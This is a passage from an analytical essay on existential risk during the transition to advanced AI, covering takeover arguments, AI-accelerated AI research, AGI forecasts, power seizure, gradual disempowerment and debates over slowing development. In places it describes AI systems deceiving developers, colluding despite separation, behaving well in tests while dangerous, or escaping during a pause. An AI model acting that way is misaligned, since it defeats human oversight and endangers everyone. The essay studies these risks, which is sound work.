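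These objections are strong if the world has many AI systems of similar ability and the defending systems are reliable. They are weaker if developers train all the systems in similar ways, because the defenders may then share the attackers' faults. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. LeCun's argument also depends on how quickly countermeasures arrive, since one that takes a year would be little use against a system that wins in a month.

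The dispute over second attempts appears in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which compares the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more. LeCun expects engineers to improve AI gradually and correct its faults as they appear.

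Yampolskiy's comparison shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety. A risk can be very small without being zero, and people live with many such risks. His better point is that an existential mistake, unlike most failures in computer security, leaves nobody to recover from it. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, and AI developers could learn from small failures in the same way, unless a dangerous system cooperated while it was too weak to win. The early failures would then come mostly from less capable systems, and developers might draw the wrong lesson from them.

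Koçak and colleagues used language models to sort the premises on each side and found that the disputes over existential risk were mostly about forecasts and about what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable and do not disagree about what current systems can do. The result suggests that better evidence could settle much of the argument, though podcast guests are not a representative sample and the most convincing evidence might be a takeover.

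### From takeover to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that people often confuse: human extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but can never again influence its long-term future. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail and why nobody would survive anywhere people live. Evidence that an AI can deceive its developers supports one step of that argument but doesn't prove the others.

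This is a sound criticism of arguments that jump from intelligence to extinction. It weakens the claim that AI poses an existential risk less, because permanent disempowerment would also be an existential catastrophe and requires fewer steps. A system that controlled the world's industry and weapons would not have to find and kill the people on every island to disempower humanity permanently.

Sienicki and Sienicki also refuse to multiply the conditions into one figure. A person could misuse an AI with very little autonomy, so a safeguard against systems that resist human control might not prevent that misuse. For the same reason, refuting one of the four steps above would show only that AI is safer in one respect.

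They describe the control problem as a gap, *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, restrain and stop them. The two quantities have no common unit, so the equation is only shorthand. A growing gap may be harmless if the safeguards began with a large margin, and a constant gap may already be too wide. Still, comparing the two quantities helps explain why the threshold is so dangerous. A developer can make a system much more capable in a few months of training, whereas governments and companies may need years to build institutions that can supervise it.

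### How AI could speed up AI research

The gap could widen very quickly if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, because better systems would do better research and produce still better systems. Chan and colleagues focus on software because developers can put an improved program back to work almost immediately, while new chips take years to build. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

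More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the remaining problems get harder. Chan and colleagues represent the balance between added effort and harder problems by *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, holds steady if it equals 1, and slows if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, where twice the workforce does research twice as fast, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Each doubling takes 19% longer at an *r* of 0.8, 11% less time at 1.2, and 28% less at 1.9.

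The range from 1.2 to 1.9 comes from historical data on three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would advance ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. AI can practise mathematics and coding with instant feedback, but in biology it may have to wait for real experiments. Some tasks may also remain hard to automate.

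Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish three ideas. AI research becomes automatable when AI can improve AI technology as well as human researchers can at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when companies add no more staff or computers. They define an intelligence explosion as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time, which can happen in a mathematical model but not in reality. Even with full automation, progress could fizzle out if ideas became hard enough to find, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

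Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, *Ȧ* the rate at which researchers improve it, and *C* the capability of AI systems. Progress accelerates by itself if

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, and it is well below 1 in most industries. The product is the effect that runs through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. This feedback is weak if either step is weak.

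Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI was speeding up AI research enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They found that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, but had raised it by only about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by 2.4 instead of the required 4. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, but it seemed to be getting stronger.

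### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic has reported that its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The company used its own models to rate the work. This percentage doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, and Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

The non-profit METR then reached a somewhat different conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the capabilities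 index, the rate had risen 1.9-fold. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

The estimate has serious weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no important bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redaction may be responsible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the conclusion.

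Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, research as a whole could still be only twice as fast, for example if AI did 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged. Making the 55% instantaneous would raise the speed-up only to 2.2 times, because at that point the tasks AI cannot do matter more than how fast it does the rest. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

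In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, Naam found that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than influential forecasts and benchmark trends implied. This finding need not contradict METR, since Naam looked at messy everyday work and METR relied largely on test scores. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that AI might improve quickly at narrow research tasks without becoming much better at most other work.

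A doubling in the speed of AI research doesn't prove that the acceleration will sustain itself. Good AI assistants might double the pace once without increasing it further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that the amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is making AI research faster, but whether the process would continue without more people and computers is still unknown.

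### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts are hard to compare because people forecast different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones that come before or near AGI. An "automated coder" exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task, is closest to the usual meaning of AGI.

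In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates for the later milestones much closer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting.

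| Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 | thezvi, November 2026 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Unaided machines better than humans at every task | 50% by 2047 | Survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 |
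| All human occupations fully automatable | 50% by 2116 | The same survey |

Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development. Using METR's figures, they take four-fifths of a 90% acceleration, or about 72%, and estimate that AI progress has been about 1.7 times as fast. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given such an acceleration a chance of under 4%. They may well have been right to change their minds after such a surprise, but their model lacks a track record that would justify much confidence in the new dates.

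The survey is older than most of the evidence about AI doing research, so its dates probably deserve less weight now. But it still matters that the median answers to two questions that sound almost the same were 69 years apart. An AI that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet many researchers seem not to have reasoned that way. Anyone who says AGI is likely in a particular year should therefore specify which tasks it would do and whether companies would have to be using it.

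If the fastest forecasts are right, the transition could begin within about a year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought a takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi. A slower arrival would give people more time to test control methods, but it would not reduce the danger if they did little with that time.

### Seizure of power by a few people

Even an AI that always obeyed its owners might let them take over. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs, a small group could keep power with much less human help. Bostrom's 2002 paper described a group that controlled the first superintelligence. Chan and colleagues describe ways a takeover could begin earlier, including secret access to a company's best systems, targeted persuasion of important officials, and a decisive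 lead in cyberwarfare. Rivals who expected such a lead might attack before it arrived.

A lead of a few months would matter more if AI progress sped up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models lag about four months behind the best private ones. At ten times today's pace, four months would equal more than three years of current progress. The followers could accelerate too, and the lag might shrink, but a private system would probably improve first and most, while nobody outside its developer knew about it.

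Spreading the technology widely would make a seizure of power harder, since nobody could then out-think everyone else. But it would also give more people the help they might need to design a pathogen or attack computer networks. Strict control of powerful AI would make such attacks harder but a seizure of power easier. Outside inspection of AI companies carries less of either risk, because it can expose a secret project without giving its tools to the public.

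The danger of a seizure of power is probably greatest near the threshold. Before it, a conspiracy needs too many people, and after it, rival groups may have equally good systems. The danger would last longer if the leading group kept its lead. A regime that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would be very hard to remove.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without a takeover or a conspiracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argued that economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve human interests. Competition would make this hard to stop, because a company that kept human managers might lose to one that did not.

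Each decision to hand over a task to AI could be sensible. A hospital that used a more accurate AI would save lives, and a government that refused AI advice might govern badly. The loss would come from all these decisions together, especially if the same change happened in business, politics and culture at once and the change in each made it harder for people to resist it in the others.

In Kasirzadeh's related accumulative hypothesis, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and other harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which one sudden event settles humanity's fate. The accumulative hypothesis doesn't require superintelligence, so most of the damage could occur before the threshold. Explaining why survivors would never recover is as difficult here as it is for nuclear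 war. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse, and could happen in a peaceful and very rich world.

The most natural objection is that humanity might own AI systems without running them and live well on the income, as shareholders do with factories they have never visited. This objection works if developers have solved the control problem and people can still check that the solution holds. Shareholders depend on courts and police to protect their property, and if machines ran those too, human ownership would last only while the machines respected it.

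Sienicki and Sienicki give a useful test of whether a loss of control is permanent. People who delegate a decision to a system are not disempowered if they can still replace the system and take the decision back. Modern societies could not quickly do without the software that runs their banks, but they can replace it over time. A society would be disempowered once it had no realistic way to replace its systems and take decisions back, and it might not notice when that happened.

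Gradual disempowerment is therefore the main exception to the idea that AI poses a one-time risk. Like a state risk, it accumulates over time, and it may begin before AGI exists and finish long after the threshold. Even so, the best time to prevent it is early, while institutions need people enough to listen to them.

### Uploads and enhanced people

Uploading, like AI, could produce minds beyond the human range. In Bostrom's scenario of an upload that outgrows everyone else, the upload could become more capable by running faster, using more computing power or simplifying its own structure. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

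An upload would begin with a person's memories, skills and values, so nobody would have to specify its goals from scratch. This makes it less likely to want something as strange as a planet full of computers. But plenty of people would misuse absolute power, so the choice of the first person to upload could matter enormously. Nobody knows whether even a kind person's values would survive many rounds of self-modification.

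Bostrom assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. AI already does part of AI research, while nobody has scanned a human brain and run it as a working mind. If superintelligence comes first, whoever controls it will probably decide who may upload and how fast. Uploads are most dangerous if the first one remains the only one for a long time. If thousands of people uploaded within a few weeks, none would have much time to get far ahead of the others.

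Biological enhancement would be slower still. A child born with greatly improved intelligence would take about two decades to grow up and could not redesign its own brain overnight. Drugs or implants for adults might work faster, but each improvement would still need testing on living people. A sudden takeover by this route is therefore much less plausible. The main danger is that enhanced people might one day feel entitled to sacrifice everyone else.

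### The dispute over post-persons

The philosopher Nicholas Agar fears this. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) reply to him by defending creating "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, whom they call "mere persons". Moral status here means a being's claim to benefits and to protection from harm.

Agar argues from existing practice that post-persons, beings of higher moral status than persons, might be justified in sacrificing mere persons. People treat it as permissible to feed carrots, which have no moral status, to rabbits, which are sentient, and to experiment on rhesus monkeys to find better treatments for human diseases. Both practices sacrifice beings of lower status for those of higher status. Agar concludes that creating post-persons is too risky.

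The pattern could stop at persons, though. A carrot feels nothing, and on a common view a monkey lacks the capacity to reason about its life that makes a person's claims so strong. Ordinary humans would keep that capacity even if more capable beings appeared. But Agar's argument needs only a serious chance that post-persons would disagree, since they would still have power over ordinary people even if those people were right about moral status.

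Rakić and Ćirković answer that post-persons would be morally enhanced, with better moral judgement and a stronger motivation to act on it. Post-persons would presumably feel a duty to the people who made their existence possible. If mere persons already have moral inhibitions against wiping out lower species, post-persons should have even stronger ones against wiping out mere persons. This misses much of Agar's point, because the monkeys in his example are not facing extinction. Humans have protected rhesus monkeys as a species while experimenting on individuals, and it would be dreadful if post-persons treated ordinary people in a similar way. Humans have also driven many species extinct, sometimes with very little inhibition.

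Rakić and Ćirković present their second argument as deductive: morally enhanced persons make better moral judgements than mere persons, and post-persons are by definition morally enhanced, so post-persons make better moral judgements. They add that mere persons have a duty to accept what post-persons judge morally preferable, even if post-persons decide to obliterate them.

The syllogism is valid, but the conclusion about duty does not follow from it. Someone can make better judgements in general and still be wrong in a particular case. A good judge does not decide a case in which she stands to gain, and post-persons would stand to gain from any decision to sacrifice mere persons for their benefit. The argument for the duty also needs the premise that post-persons are right whenever they disagree with mere persons, or at least that mere persons should always defer to them. Rakić and Ćirković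 do not defend either claim.

A more practical problem is that the argument makes post-persons good by definition, which doesn't ensure that a real enhanced being would be good. Scientists trying to create a post-person might produce someone brilliant but as selfish as ordinary people, or someone who acted with perfect consistency on a terrible belief. Such a being would not meet the definition but would be just as dangerous. Rakić and Ćirković's diagram of possible futures includes "morally non-enhanced post-persons", which their definition seems to rule out. Ordinary people would have to judge whether an enhancement had worked before they trusted its recipient with power. AI developers face much the same problem with a system that behaves well in tests.

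The argument also gives mere persons no protection, because it implies that post-persons act rightly whether they treat mere persons well or destroy them. No behaviour could then count as evidence that the enhancement had failed. Agar asked whether creating such beings would be safe, and proving that any harm they did would be justified does not answer that question.

Rakić and Ćirković have a better case for moral enhancement as a way to reduce other risks. They fear that the alternatives are extinction and a totalitarian state with enough surveillance to prevent it. People who cared more about the long term and respected one another's freedom might need less surveillance. They insist that enhancement must be voluntary, because compulsory treatment would take away freedom and could become a tool of repression. But Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who once favoured compulsory treatment,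 pointed out that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to want it. A voluntary programme could improve most of humanity and still miss the few people who would use a pathogen or an AI to do great harm.

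## Does it matter which technology comes first, and how fast?

The total risk of the transition depends on the order in which the technologies arrive and on how long people have to prepare for each. Order matters because each technology can change how dangerous the next one is. A superintelligence that people could trust might design defences against engineered diseases and hostile replicators, while one that arrived before anyone knew how to control it might kill everyone. If the risks were independent, their order would make no difference, since a 10% risk followed by an 8% risk leaves the same chance of survival as an 8% risk followed by a 10% one.

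### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Bostrom doubted in 2002 that anyone could permanently prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or big factories. A few violations of a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer do little harm, but a single release of a replicator that could live in the wild might be fatal. He thought people had more influence over when technologies arrive, and recommended differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

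In biotechnology, this would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective clothing and sensors as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible. In nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers can attack. Bostrom thought an advance that helped attack and defence equally would make no difference to security, unless a responsible country made it and increased its lead over potential enemies. Relying on that exception is risky, because almost every government considers itself responsible, and a rival may respond to the lead by starting an arms race.

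It is also often hard to tell which technologies are protective. An AI model that helps design vaccines may also help design pathogens, whereas a building's air filter is of little use to an attacker. Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would make rules easier to enforce, but it would also make a bad government harder to remove.

### The argument for superintelligence first

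Bostrom thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting, even though he ranked it fourth among the possible causes of sudden extinction. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, so postponing it would not avoid them. An early superintelligence could also reduce other risks by advising governments and by speeding up nanotechnology so much that the window of vulnerability would be short. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

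If the order were reversed, and a laboratory built the first general assembler while others were close behind and defences were far off, he thought responsible countries should restrict and monitor the technology everywhere, press any country that refused to join them, and use force if persuasion failed. A superintelligence that could quickly design a defence might make these measures unnecessary.

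To illustrate with hypothetical numbers how large the advantage could be, suppose AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and nanotechnology carries 8%. The chance of getting through both is 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828, so the total risk is 17.2%. Now suppose AI comes first and, if it is safe, cuts the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. The chance of getting through both rises to 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the total risk falls to 10.9%.

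But building AI in a hurry may make it more dangerous. The two orders are equally safe when the AI risk, *x*, satisfies (1 − *x*) × 0.99 = 0.828, which gives *x* = 16.4%. If putting AI first raised its risk from 10% to above that level, it would be safer to let nanotechnology come first. If a safe AI cut the risk from nanotechnology only to 4%, the threshold would be about 13.8%.

AI might well help less if several rival countries each had a superintelligence. Faster progress in nanotechnology would bring both weapons and defences sooner, and each country might use its own AI to get ahead in the arms race that Gubrud feared. Bostrom's argument works best if whoever has the first superintelligence can set up a worldwide defence before anyone else can build the weapons.

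The argument also depends on Bostrom's claim that nobody can avoid the risk from AI. In the example, a world that faced nanotechnology and never built a superintelligence would run a risk of 8%, lower than 10.9%. This is one reason to consider a global ban on advanced AI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advocate, although Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually. His doubts about permanent bans partly answer this objection. If a ban did last forever, it might leave humanity stagnant, which he counts as an existential catastrophe.

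Bostrom allowed one main exception to his ordering. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so people who think uploads would be safer than AI might want nanotechnology first. The case for promoting brain emulation, the technique behind uploading, is stronger for someone who is pessimistic about people's ability to control AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's 2014 book. It is weaker for someone who fears that brain research would first produce an AI loosely modelled on the brain, or that a second transition, from uploads to AI, would follow.

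Uploading first is harder to justify because the transition to AI would still follow. If uploading carried a 4% risk and going straight to AI carried a 10% risk, uploading first would be safer only if it cut the later risk from AI to below 6.25% (0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.90).

AI is now far ahead of both assemblers and uploads, so the order Bostrom was writing about is probably settled. The practical question is mostly how fast to develop AI, and what other dangers people would face if they waited.

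### The argument for delay

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the benefits and drawbacks of delaying superintelligence by a year. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He guessed that each further year of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would lower that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, bringing superintelligence forward by a little over six years would cancel the advantage in the example above.

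To estimate the existential risk added by waiting, McAleese used Toby Ord's estimates for natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage, which together come to only about 0.003% a year. If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese concluded that humanity could then wait 1,000 years without much extra risk. Waiting that long would add about 3%, but there would be little reason to do so, since by his own guesses fifty years of research would remove almost all the danger from AI.

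New technologies make waiting more expensive. Ord's estimates for this century were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers. McAleese combined them into a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and thought this left the choice between haste and delay uncertain. (The example borrows the 8%, which is probably much too high for nanotechnology alone.)

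However, the two totals are a poor guide to whether to wait one more year. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% risk is about 0.08% a year, roughly a twelfth of the reduction McAleese expected from a year of alignment research. He wrote that speeding up AI makes sense only if a year without it adds more than about one percentage point of risk, so his figures clearly favour delay. They would favour haste only if most of the 8% fell within a few years, or if alignment research were much less productive than he guessed.

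McAleese objected to putting superintelligence first mainly because it would leave less time for alignment research. Slowing the other dangerous technologies would also put superintelligence first, without reducing that time. But he also listed ways delay could make AI more dangerous. As computers get cheaper, more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no money for safety work. A war between great powers during the delay could destroy the cooperation that a careful transition needs. On the other hand, a long enough delay might allow people with enhanced intelligence to work on alignment.

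Sotos argued that software far better than people at biotechnology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at nearly everything, including biotechnology. Malicious people could use that software to threaten civilisation before a superintelligence exists. If people already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, even a murderous superintelligence could add at most one percentage point to the risk over that time. Sotos called the idea of urgently building a friendly superintelligence to rescue civilisation "the pinnacle of hubris".

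The order he describes is likely but not certain, since a single system could become superhuman at biology and at everything else at about the same time. His 99% figure is invented. But his preferred remedy, making dangerous systems harder to misuse, would work whichever came first. Better security for laboratories, power stations and water supplies would help against both a human attacker and a hostile AI.

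### How long to wait

If *h* is the annual background risk and *r* is the risk from launching a superintelligence after waiting *t* years, the chance of a good outcome is e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*). This formula assumes that a successful launch removes all background risk. Waiting improves the chance as long as the yearly fall in *r*, divided by 1 − *r*, is greater than *h*. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence cites the same rule from earlier work.

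The table shows the results if safety work cuts the remaining risk from AI by a tenth each year. This assumption is more optimistic than McAleese's at first and less optimistic later.

| Annual risk while waiting | AI risk at the best time to launch | Wait if AI risk starts at 10% | Wait if AI risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 44 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years | 38 years |
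| 1% | 8.7% | 1 year | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 19% | None | 9 years |

McAleese's figures for all non-AI risks total just under 0.1% a year, so the second row is closest to his view. Someone who expects cheap engineered pathogens to push the background risk to 1% a year should accept a far more dangerous AI. Much of the disagreement about timing could therefore come from different views about biology and war, even among people who agree about AI.

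The last row differs because it counts each person's own death as the danger of waiting. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom asked when superintelligence should arrive for the good of people already alive. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, equivalent to a constant 2.5% annual risk of dying (1 ÷ 40), and that a superintelligence able to cure ageing would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, and *x* is the risk that launching kills everyone, launching would lengthen the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true even at a 97% risk. If people can wait for AI to become safer, he found that the best delay is usually less than ten years.

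His preferred strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can learn most about a system's safety once they have the system, so he would reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it fully. He imagined weeks or months of very rapid progress in safety, followed by about a year of fairly rapid progress, after which further delay would help less. The length of the pause should also depend on test results.

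But somebody has to be able to pause at that moment. A company with a rival a few months behind would be under great pressure to stop waiting. A system capable enough to teach researchers what they need to know might also be capable enough to escape, or valuable enough for someone to steal. Bostrom listed many other ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to the military or to less careful countries, or hardware improvements could build up and cause a sudden leap once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and enforcing it could require a totalitarian state.

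Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who might live in the future, so it is of little use for judging existential risk. He originally planned to analyse the question with future people included, but postponed this to later work that he admitted "might never get done". He had found in earlier work that, when future people are counted, even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk. For someone concerned with the whole future, a death from ordinary causes during the delay is still a tragedy, but preventing it does not justify a large gamble with everyone's descendants.

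The mathematician Olle Häggström was angry about the omission. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argued that Bostrom was responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first. He also thought that most people would reject the gamble if asked, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The point about consent is strong even within Bostrom's framework, because Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick gain most from haste, while healthy young people have less reason to hurry. A launch date that maximises the average benefit would therefore impose a risk on many people who would be better off with a later one.

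### When moving faster is safer

Delay looks worse if the danger comes from staying at a particular level of technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a world in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk then depends on the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. If civilisation spends 20 years at a level that carries a 1% annual risk, the chance of a catastrophe is 18%. Passing through in ten years cuts this to just under 10%, while staying there forever makes a catastrophe certain.

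They conclude that speeding up all technology equally either lowers the total risk or, if a catastrophe was inevitable, makes no difference. People at the time might think the acceleration was a mistake if the hazard rate rose temporarily. They also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so growth could first raise the hazard rate and then lower it.

The argument has less force for AI than for dangers such as nuclear war. It applies to speeding up technology in general, which is very different from speeding up AI ahead of everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves with time, whatever happens to technology. Speeding up technology alone can then make catastrophe certain in a future that people might have survived. AI may well be like this if laws, institutions and safety research need years to develop, however fast computers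 become.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also changes for transition risks. If each new technology carries a fixed, one-time risk, reaching it sooner changes only when people face that risk. Acceleration increases the total risk if it also leaves less time to prepare. They agree that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

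### Calls to slow AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control this pace (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and said society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

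Such an option is valuable even to someone who now favours speed, because new evidence could show that AI is more dangerous than expected. No company can currently create it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. A laboratory that slowed down by itself would lose ground and might not make the world much safer.

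Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn a lot from current models. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually among governments worldwide. But he did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies.

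By McAleese's guess, two years of research would lower the risk by only two percentage points, so Amodei must expect much faster progress in safety. Like Bostrom, he thinks researchers learn most from real systems, but he wants the extra time before AI reaches critical capabilities, while Bostrom would take most of it after AGI exists. Amodei's timing seems safer if AI is about to speed up AI research, because much more powerful AI might then follow AGI very quickly.

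Some opponents of slowing down think it is the greater danger. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Losing a technological race is not in itself an existential catastrophe, though it could become one if the winner used AI to impose a permanent tyranny. That danger exists whichever country wins.

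Other critics think Amodei's proposal is far too weak. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver ought to stop, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he called even that comparison too generous. If there were six more generations of models before AI became extremely dangerous, the promise would add 84 days at most. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi added that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes its competitors to go faster.

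Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

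This disagreement is largely about how quickly safety research can reduce the risk. If one or two years of research are enough, the United States might be able to slow down without losing its lead. If it takes decades, only an international agreement could provide the time, and the dangers of waiting would matter much more. Each year of delay would be more dangerous if the agreement restrained the largest AI projects but let tools for designing pathogens spread freely.

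## What could still ruin a posthuman civilisation?

Suppose the first superintelligences do what people want, no small group has taken over, and the defences against engineered pathogens and hostile replicators work. The civilisation that follows could still slowly lose what made it worth having, even while growing richer and cleverer. Bostrom's chief worry about this stage was evolution, but his proposed remedy is also seriously dangerous.

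### How competition could wear away what people value

An appendix to Bostrom's 2002 paper sets out the argument in eleven steps. He offered it as a suggestive story rather than a proof.

1. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to people, but this is a single case, and nobody would be around to notice a case that went differently. It is poor evidence that evolution tends to improve things.
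2. Humans seem to have stopped evolving only because evolution takes many generations.
3. Human generations are long, at least fifteen years or so.
4. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves ahead of any change, so they could evolve very quickly.
5. The activities people value may not be the most productive ones, and anyone who spends resources on such "hobbies" competes at a disadvantage.
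6. Losing a competition can mean owning a shrinking share of everything, or it can mean owning less and less until nothing is left.
7. If property rights held almost perfectly across cosmic distances, hobbyists would lose only their share. That might or might not amount to a catastrophe.
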